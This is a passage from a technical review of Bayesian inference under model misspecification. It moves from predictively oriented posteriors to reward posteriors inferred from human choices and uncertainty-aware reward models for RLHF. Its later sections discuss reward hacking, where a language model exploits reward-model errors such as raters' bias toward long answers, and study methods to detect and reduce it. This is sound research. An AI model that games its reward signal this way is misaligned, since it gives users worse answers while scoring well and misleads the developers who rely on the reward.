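where $\bar p_{-j}$ is the average forecast of the other particles and $B_j$ is random noise. A common sampler for ordinary posteriors has the same form, but with the particle's own density $p(x_i\mid\theta_j)$ in the denominator. Using the other particles' forecast means that observations they explain badly exert a stronger pull, so the particles spread out.

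The method becomes exact only with infinitely many particles and infinitely small time steps, but the experiments used 16 to 256 particles. McLatchie and colleagues describe simple implementations as computationally demanding in general and infeasible for high-dimensional problems.

Their follow-up of October 2026 makes the computation easier. McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, show that for a fixed number $m$ of particles, the process settles into a distribution with an explicit density up to a constant:

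$$q(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m\mid x)\;\propto\;\prod_{j=1}^m p(\theta_j)\;\exp\left\{-m\eta\sum_i S\Big(\tfrac1m\sum_{j=1}^m p_{\theta_j},\,x_i\Big)\right\}.$$

This is a Gibbs posterior over all $m$ particles jointly. An analyst can sample from it with any MCMC method, including those that adapt the step size automatically or need no gradients, and then pool the particles.

With one particle, the formula gives the ordinary Gibbs posterior, so under the log score with $\eta=1$ the shop orders 1.28. With two particles and plenty of data, the particles settle at about −2.37 and 2.37. The shop then orders 3.22 and regret falls from 0.265 to 0.013, so most of the benefit comes from adding the second particle.

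With $m$ particles, the bound for the forecast is the exact method's bound plus an error of order $1/m$. The posterior itself has a weaker guarantee. With $n$ observations, its KL divergence from the exact solution is at most of order $\eta n/m$, so at $\eta=1$ this bound is small only when there are many more particles than observations.

### Experiments and a physics application

McLatchie and colleagues built a classification problem that a mixture can solve exactly. The inputs fill a square. Labels are always 0 in the top-left quarter, always 1 in the bottom-right quarter and random in the other two. No single logistic regression describes this pattern, but the average of two does. One predicts 1 on the right half, and the other predicts 1 on the bottom half. With 1,000 observations, the predictively oriented posterior recovered both boundaries, while the exact posterior concentrated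 on a diagonal boundary and was overconfident in the two random quarters.

They also fitted linear regressions to 500 simulated observations that had heavy-tailed noise, a coefficient that switched randomly between −2 and 2, or both. Their posterior gave better forecasts on 1,000 test points than the Gibbs posterior did, and it reflected both values of the coefficient.

The largest test was to predict the redshift of about 78,000 galaxies and quasars from their brightness and colours. Redshifts have a long upper tail, and the exact posterior's forecast intervals were overconfident at levels above 90%. The new posterior had much better coverage and a better log score. But the regression assumed normal noise with the same fixed variance for every object, and the experiment doesn't compare the method with the obvious alternative, a regression whose noise can be skewed or vary between objects.

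*Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (White, Bandy and Portone, 2025) applies the idea to physical models. Engineers sometimes add adjustable terms to an equation to represent physics it leaves out. The terms reduce misspecification but seldom remove it, so an ordinary posterior can still become overconfident. In a simulation of a contaminant spreading through porous ground, fitting the added terms by the log score of the averaged forecast gave better forecast uncertainty and less biased parameters than standard variational inference.

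Such simulations take a lot of computation, and often their likelihood has no formula. In these cases, White and colleagues estimate the forecast density separately for each measurement. This makes the calculation feasible but ignores how the measurements vary together, so a forecast could fit each location well and still give the wrong total amount of contaminant.

### A distribution that is no longer a belief about one parameter

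Unlike the exact posterior, the predictively oriented posterior can't be updated one observation at a time, because $p_q(x_i)$ appears in the weight of every past observation and changes whenever $q$ does. The shop would have to keep all its records and solve the problem again as new data arrive. The update is therefore not coherent in the sense of Bissiri and colleagues.

The posterior $N(0,8)$ also has a different meaning. It describes the spread of daily means that would produce the observed variation, not the shop's uncertainty about average demand, which the shop knows to within about 0.3 after 100 days. Suppose the shop again has to estimate its long-run average, with low guesses penalized nine times as heavily as high ones. If it used the 0.9 quantile of $N(0,8)$, it would add 3.6 to its sample average. Its expected loss would be about 0.36, compared with 0.053 for the sandwich correction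 and 0.079 for the exact posterior.

The same problem arises when a decision covers several days. Suppose the shop places one order for seven days, and the same pinball loss applies to the week's total demand. Days are independent, so the total has a variance of 63.

| Forecast for the week | Variance | Order | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior in the limit | 7 | 3.4 | 0.70 |
| $N(0,8)$, one $\theta$ for the whole week | 399 | 25.6 | 1.17 |
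| $N(0,8)$, a new $\theta$ each day | 63 | 10.2 | 0 |

The usual Bayesian calculation draws $\theta$ once and uses it for all seven days. With the new posterior, this gives a worse order than the exact posterior does. The shop has to know that the score used single-day forecasts and that $\theta$ should be redrawn each day.

Peaks in the posterior are a reason to look for groups in the data, but they don't prove that the groups exist. In data on 5,988 golf putts, McLatchie and colleagues found two peaks for the effect of distance and suggest that there may be two groups of golfers. But very different posteriors can give almost the same forecast. In the shop's model, replacing $N(0,8)$ with spikes at every even number, weighted in proportion to the same curve, changes the forecast density by at most about 2.5%, a difference that would take thousands of days of data to detect. The theorem that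 the posterior itself converges, and not only its forecast, assumes convex recovery and that similar forecasts imply similar posteriors.

An analyst who suspects that a parameter varies can include that variation in the model. The shop could give each day its own mean, drawn from a normal distribution with unknown variance. Ordinary Bayesian updating would recover the variance of 8, give the right daily and weekly orders, and keep the uncertainty about average demand separate from the daily variation. Scoring the averaged forecast is more useful when the analyst doesn't know which parameters vary or how.

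## Posteriors over reward functions

The shop sees demand every day, so it can work out what each order cost and correct its rule. A system that learns what people want usually has only their choices as evidence. Its designers describe those wants with a reward function, which assigns a number to every possible behaviour. They infer the function from demonstrations, corrections or comparisons, which gives a reward posterior, a probability distribution over candidate reward functions. The likelihood is a model of how people choose, and no such model is exactly right.

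### From choices to rewards

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of feedback as a choice from a set of options $C$. In the Boltzmann model, a person with reward function $r$ picks option $c$ with probability

$$P(c\mid r,C)=\frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{\beta r(c')}} .$$

The person picks at random when the rationality parameter $\beta$ is 0 and nearly always picks the best option when $\beta$ is large. Multiplying the probability of the person's choice given $r$ by a prior $P(r)$ and normalizing gives the reward posterior.

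The set $C$ contains the two behaviours on offer in a comparison, and every behaviour the person could have shown in a demonstration. When someone switches a robot off, they could also have done nothing. Jeon and colleagues treat doing nothing as choosing the movement the robot was about to make, and switching off as choosing the movement so far, followed by standing still. The switch-off is then evidence that the planned movement has the lower reward.

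With two options, the formula becomes $P(A)=\sigma(\beta(r_A-r_B))$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. At $\beta=1$ this is the Bradley–Terry model, the usual likelihood for comparisons of text.

The Bayes action is the option with the highest average reward under the posterior. But what the person loses is the regret under their true reward function $r^*$,

$$\max_{a'}r^*(a')-r^*(a),$$

and no data set of choices contains this number.

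### Scaling β and raising the likelihood to a power

$\beta$ and the learning rate $\eta$ are easy to confuse because both affect how strongly a choice moves the posterior. If someone chooses A over B, the likelihood is $\sigma(\beta d)$, where $d=r_A-r_B$. A power posterior replaces this with $\sigma(\beta d)^\eta$.

When $\beta=\eta=1$, the likelihood ratio between $d=1$ and $d=-1$ is 2.7, and doubling either parameter raises it to 7.4. But for $d=1$ and $d=0$, doubling $\beta$ gives a ratio of 1.76, while doubling $\eta$ gives 2.14.

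The difference matters more with repeated choices. Suppose people choose A in 70 of 100 comparisons and the prior on $d$ is wide.

| Setting | Centre of the posterior for $d$ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta=1$, $\eta=1$ | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| $\beta=1$, $\eta=2$ | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| $\beta=1$, $\eta=0.5$ | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| $\beta=2$, $\eta=1$ | 0.42 | 0.11 |

Changing $\eta$ changes only the spread of the posterior. Setting $\beta=2$ assumes that the same people choose more reliably, so their 30 choices of B imply that A is not much better. If providing A costs the equivalent of 0.6 units of reward, the system should provide it under $\beta=1$ but not under $\beta=2$. When the system only ranks options and the scale of the reward is unconstrained, $\beta$ does not affect the ranking.

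### Options the person never had

The Boltzmann formula requires the correct choice set $C$. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who notices only the flashy, expensive packet of peanuts and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheap packet will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

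The error can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a person has two routes, one across five squares of lava and one across six, and takes the first. The reward is $w$ times the number of lava squares, where $w$ is either −1 or 1, and $\beta=1$. If the robot knows the two options, the choice favours $w=-1$ by 2.7 to 1. If it assumes instead that there were three routes, crossing five, two and one squares, the choice favours $w=1$ by 71 to 1. Tempering doesn't correct this, because raising a likelihood ratio to a positive power can't move it from one side of 1 to the other. At $\eta=0.1$ the choice still favours $w=1$, by 1.5 to 1.

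Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four grid worlds, with 24 cases of each kind. They measured regret against the behaviour the robot would have chosen if it had known the right options, so regret is negative when an error happens to lead to better behaviour.

| Could the person choose the best option? | Robot's assumed options | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of the real ones | 0.04 |
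| Yes | All the real ones and more | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly overlapping with the real ones | −0.001 |
| No | All the real ones and more | 0.23 |
| No | Partly overlapping with the real ones | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors didn't change the robot's behaviour. The high mean in the last row comes from a few very bad cases, with regret as high as 24.7. These can happen when the person's best available option is the worst one on the robot's list, as in the lava example.

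The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the real set and the assumed set reverses the sign of the regret, provided the person would make the same choice from either set. When both arrangements are equally likely, the average regret is exactly zero. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. But their simulated choice sets were mostly random, and the options that real people overlook are not. In a fifth grid world, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot assumed a set that also included a route that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere, and regret was 0.67.

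### How accurate a model of people has to be

Even when the Boltzmann model includes the right options, people are short-sighted, overconfident and inconsistent in ways it does not capture. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a small error in the model of the person can cause a large error in the inferred reward.

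In the worst case, a small error in the assumed model of a person can lead to a badly wrong inferred reward. They prove this for any problem with continuous actions, any dataset and any assumed model. For any chosen KL divergence, however small, there is a true pattern of behaviour that stays within that divergence of the assumed one in every situation and makes the observed actions the most likely ones, yet the squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters is more than half the largest possible.

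In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and under the assumed model a number near 1 suggests a reward parameter $\theta$ near 1. The true model is the same except that when $\theta$ is below 0.001, numbers in a tiny interval around the observed one are a billion times more likely. The interval is so narrow that it still has very little probability, so the two models almost agree. But because the observed number lies in that interval, under the true model it suggests a $\theta$ near 0.

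Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since the person's bias has to occur in exactly the actions that were recorded. They also prove that if the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, with curvature at least $c$, then the expected squared error in the reward is at most $2/c$ times the average KL divergence between the true and assumed behaviour. Under this condition, a more accurate model of people's behaviour lowers the bound on the error.

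Their experiments are consistent with the milder theorem. They simulated people who give too little weight to chance or to the future in grid worlds, and people who misjudge engine power or are still learning in a spacecraft-landing game. They also recorded ten people playing the landing game and moved the assumed model in steps from near-perfect play towards a model trained to imitate those players. The reward error fell along with the modelling error, and no small modelling error produced a terrible reward. However, each experiment had only one unknown reward parameter, and a reward for language can go wrong in far more ways.

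These results concern the distance between reward parameters, not regret. Hong and colleagues point out that performance cannot be bounded without knowing the environment in which the system will act, because in some environments a small difference in rewards leads to a large loss.

Bigger modelling errors can make the posterior less accurate than the prior. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with several systematic biases and computed exact posteriors over 64 candidate reward functions. Treating a biased person as merely noisy, as the Boltzmann model does, could give the true reward less probability than the prior did. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than the Boltzmann model.

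They also found that a bias can help reward inference if the model includes it. In a driving simulation with four candidate rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved similarly under all four, and the average log loss was 1.383, close to the 1.386 from guessing evenly among them. A driver who planned only three steps ahead behaved differently under different rewards, and the log loss fell to 0.690.

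### Lowering β when no reward explains the feedback

An early remedy is to learn $\beta$ along with the reward. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) keep a joint posterior over both in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Suppose someone pushes a robot arm down to keep a cup close to the table, but none of the robot's candidate rewards involves the distance to the table. At high $\beta$ the push is unlikely under every candidate, so the posterior shifts toward low $\beta$. At low $\beta$ the push is only weak evidence about the reward, and the robot hardly changes its behaviour. When some candidate explains the feedback well, $\beta$ stays high and the robot learns as usual.

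Bobu and colleagues tested this on a seven-joint robot arm, using recorded demonstrations and a study in which people corrected the arm by hand. The tasks had few candidate features. They warn that a richer set of candidates makes it easier for a wrong reward to explain the feedback, in which case $\beta$ doesn't fall.

The lava example shows both outcomes. If the robot considers only $w=-1$, the choice of five squares is 25 times as likely at $\beta=0$ as at $\beta=1$, so the robot rightly treats it as noise. If the robot also considers $w=1$, that candidate gives the choice a probability of 0.94, and the robot confidently concludes that $w=1$, the opposite of the truth.

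A single $\beta$ also weakens the evidence about every feature, although people usually attend to some features and neglect others. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature its own $\beta$. They use an earlier method to detect which features a person's demonstrations taught badly, and a language model to judge which are irrelevant to the task. The new prior is flat for the badly taught features, keeps the weights of the irrelevant ones near zero, and retains what the demonstrations taught about the rest. The robot then asks the person to compare two movements that differ in the badly taught features, and explains which features to look at. The likelihood for the answer sets $\beta$ to zero for all other features.

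In two simulated tasks where the robot could ask only a few questions, the new prior beat the standard method of choosing them by up to 30.8%. In a study with real users, the prior and the explanations each improved the recovered reward significantly. The likelihood assumes that people follow the explanation. If someone answers based on another feature, the robot will attribute the answer to the wrong cause.

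### Reward posteriors for language models

Developers of language models use comparisons on a much larger scale in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and a neural network called a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If training exploits errors in the reward model, the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls, which researchers call reward hacking.

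A standard reward model returns a single score. Several methods add a measure of uncertainty:

- A Bayesian linear head keeps most of the network fixed and puts a posterior on the last layer only. The network turns each answer into a vector $z$, and the reward is $w^\top z$.
- An ensemble trains several reward models, or several small additions to one model, and uses the spread of their scores.
- Monte Carlo dropout measures how much the score varies across several dropout passes.

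The posterior for a linear head is usually a Laplace approximation with inverse covariance

$$H=\sum_i s_i\,(z_i^+-z_i^-)(z_i^+-z_i^-)^\top+\lambda I,$$

where $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$ are the vectors of the preferred and the rejected answer, $\lambda$ is the precision of the prior, and $s_i=p_i(1-p_i)$ for a predicted choice probability $p_i$. The standard deviation of an answer's reward is $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}$.

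Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, apply this to the last layer of a small model and use the uncertainty to choose which answers to compare next. Another reward model stood in for the human rater. After 1,400 comparisons, test accuracy was between 0.577 and 0.597 for their variants and 0.561 for ordinary RLHF. After 3,500 comparisons, in a single run, the best variant reached 0.635 and ordinary RLHF 0.549. The experiment tests whether the posterior helps to choose comparisons, but not whether its uncertainty is accurate.

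Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, put the posterior on the probability that one answer beats another. Their network takes up to 16 example comparisons and a new pair of answers, and returns a Beta distribution. They train it with a tempered variational objective, whose KL penalty shrinks as the number of examples grows. With a uniform prior and a penalty weight of 1, the optimal predicted probability for the preferred answer is 2/3. With a weight of 1/16 it is 17/18, as if raters had chosen that answer 16 times. The penalty keeps the probability below 1 but doesn't change which answer the training data favour. More examples raised accuracy on one benchmark from 60.5% to 70.8%.

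*RewardUQ* (2026) is the broadest comparison of methods so far. It tested dropout, a Bayesian linear head and two kinds of ensemble, using language models with up to 32 billion parameters. It trained them on three data sets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested them on a separate benchmark. Its ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones.

The linear head scored highest in most settings but lost to an ensemble of small networks on one data set. The model's size and starting point mattered more than the method. Both methods did much better on a model already trained to predict preferences than on a general one.

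In the two models examined in detail, predicted choice probabilities were off by less than 0.1 on average, though the smaller model was slightly overconfident when it made confident predictions. The upper and lower bounds had errors below 0.01, but this measure counts an error only when the bounds exclude the observed frequency, so very wide bounds would score zero.

For speed, *RewardUQ* leaves out the factors $s_i$ in the linear head. Each factor has the form $p(1-p)$, which is at most 1/4, so leaving it out makes every comparison count at least four times as much, as a learning rate of 4 or higher would. Rescaling the standard deviations can offset this on average, but it can't restore the differences in weight between comparisons.

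All of these tests score predictions of raters' choices. *RewardUQ* did not train language models against its reward models. A reward model's predictions of raters' choices can be perfectly calibrated and still lead to bad answers if those choices differ from what people want.

### Raters who like long answers

Suppose a user cares only about quality, but raters also favour length. If one answer exceeds another by $\Delta q$ in quality and $\Delta l$ in length, the log odds that a rater prefers it are $\Delta q+0.5\,\Delta l$. The system must choose between a short answer and a padded one.

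| Answer | Quality | Length | Reward inferred from raters | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Padded | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |

The candidate rewards have one weight for quality and one for length, with a wide prior and $\beta=1$. The exact posterior concentrates on a weight of 1 for quality and 0.5 for length, so the system gives the padded answer and its regret is 1. The model forecasts the raters' choices perfectly, so checking it against those choices would not reveal the problem.

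Optimizing harder makes this worse. RLHF usually penalizes the KL divergence from the original language model. With penalty $k$, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/k}$ and renormalizes. If both answers start out equally likely, the padded one gets 62% of the probability at $k=1$ and 99% at $k=0.1$. It would get 27% at $k=1$ under the true reward.

The methods from earlier sections don't help here. The following results are calculations for this example, not experimental findings.

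Loss calibration needs a decision loss, and the only regret it can compute is the regret under its own posterior,

$$\mathbb E_{r\sim q}\Big[\max_{a'}r(a')-r(a)\Big].$$

In the limit this is 0 for the padded answer and 0.5 for the short one. Calibrating to it confirms the mistake.

A Gibbs posterior can replace the likelihood with a loss that counts how many of the raters' choices a reward function predicts wrongly. The reward function that predicts those choices best gives length half the weight of quality, so the posterior concentrates on that ratio. A learned decision rule would also learn to reward length, because the only outcomes available to train it are raters' approvals.

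A power posterior has the same limit as the exact posterior. With a prior centred at zero and few comparisons, a small $\eta$ shrinks both weights in roughly the same proportion, so the padded answer still gets the higher reward. Tuning $\eta$ for coverage gives an accurate interval around 0.5, but the correct length weight is 0. The predictively oriented posterior also concentrates on 0.5, because mixing reward functions can't improve on a forecast that is already right. For the same reason, learning $\beta$ wouldn't lower the estimated length weight.

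The system would choose correctly if its candidate rewards left out length. It would then treat the raters' preference for length as noise. This works only because the designer already knows that length has no value, which the raters' choices don't reveal.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) uses a softer version of this assumption. Its variational posterior describes the reward as a sum of a few non-negative factors, with a prior that switches most factors off. The method targets biases towards length and style, and the paper reports substantially less reward hacking than strong baselines. In the two-weight example, such a prior could remove length from the reward when there are few comparisons. With enough comparisons, the evidence for a length weight of 0.5 would outweigh any fixed prior that doesn't rule that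 weight out.

### Where the missing information could come from

We can at least make the system represent its uncertainty about what it can't learn. Let $v$ be the true value of a unit of length and $b$ the raters' shared bias, so that their choices depend on $v+b$. Give $v$ and $b$ independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Suppose unlimited comparisons establish that $v+b=0.5$. They still don't show how much of that sum is $v$ and how much is $b$, so the posterior for $v$ has mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.35, however many raters answer.

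The padded answer now has an average reward of 1.75, so the system gives the short one. The choice of the two priors produced this improvement. Chan and colleagues found that a model with roughly the right type of bias often did much better than one with no bias, which supports the general idea.

New information has to separate $v$ from $b$. An outcome audit could check whether longer answers helped users solve their problems. Suppose 16 audits each give an unbiased estimate of $v$ with a standard error of 1, and the estimates average zero. Another source of information is a trusted label, for instance from an expert with time to check both answers. Suppose the expert is right 90% of the time, compares these two answers, and prefers the short one.

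| Information | Mean of $v$ | Probability that the padded answer is better | Expected regret of the short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited ordinary comparisons | 0.25 | 41% | 0.31 |
| The same and 16 audits | 0.08 | 11% | 0.03 |
| The same and one trusted label | 0.06 | 7% | 0.05 |

One label helps a lot because it concerns the decision being made. This suggests using trusted labels on answers the trained policy would give, especially those that score far above the rest. The suggestion is an untested inference from the example, and it assumes that the audits and labels are free of the raters' bias.

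A system that chooses questions by posterior uncertainty may not get these answers. If the model has no term for bias, a large set of comparisons leaves almost no uncertainty about the length weight, so this criterion gives no reason to ask about it.

One can also combine several types of feedback. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. At least one source is misleading, and multiplying the two likelihoods doesn't reveal which.

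In the length example, suppose comparisons give a length weight of 0.5 and users' own edits give −0.1, each with a standard error of 0.05. Multiplying the two likelihoods gives a combined estimate of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.035. This standard error is smaller than either source's, even though the combined estimate is six of the original standard errors away from both.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues instead seek a broader distribution that covers both sources and the compromises between them, but stays narrow where the sources imply the same behaviour. Their method did this reasonably well in a toy environment. They acknowledge that if both sources favour something undesirable, the combined distribution will strongly favour it too. For example, ratings and comparisons from the same raters would probably both favour longer responses.

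### Using the posterior cautiously

A system can also avoid options whose reward is uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a cautious score by letting an adversary change the reward distribution and pay $k$ times the KL divergence for doing so. The worst the adversary can achieve is

$$-k\log\mathbb E\big[e^{-r/k}\big],$$

which for a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$ equals $\mu-s^2/2k$. For large $k$ it approaches the mean, and for small $k$ the lowest possible reward. Averaging an ensemble, penalizing its variance and taking its lowest score are therefore versions of one rule.

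The versions can differ a lot. Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 1 and two give it −1. At $k=0.1$, the exact formula gives −0.84, but the variance penalty gives −2.96, far below any model's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as a default because small ensembles give poor estimates of the distribution's finer details. Their paper is theoretical, and they stress that caution is only as informative as the posterior it is based on.

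The length example shows why if we add a third answer with quality 1 and length 5. Under the posterior that allows for bias, its reward has mean 2.25 and variance 3.1. This mean is higher than the short answer's, but at $k=1$ the penalty lowers the third answer's score to 0.69, and the system correctly gives the short answer. Without the bias term, ten thousand comparisons might leave a standard deviation of 0.02 on the length weight. The third answer's mean reward is then 3.5, the penalty is only 0.005, and the system gives the longest answer.

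Caution can also be a mistake. If users really valued length at 0.5 per unit, they would get 1.5 less reward from the short answer than from the longest one.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make each training step more cautious without using a posterior. For every answer, they calculate how much the reward model's last layer would have to change for the answer's score to cross its group's average, which would reverse the direction of training on that answer. Answers close to crossing get less weight. In tests on summarization and instruction following, this method had a higher win rate in most settings than the alternatives, which included a variance penalty on an ensemble.

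A separate "gold" reward model judged those wins, so the tests cover only errors that the gold model doesn't share. Ono and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which training still exploited misleading features when every member of an ensemble rewarded them. Reward models trained on the same raters, who favor longer responses, would all reward length, so neither the spread of their scores nor a penalty based on that spread would reveal the error.
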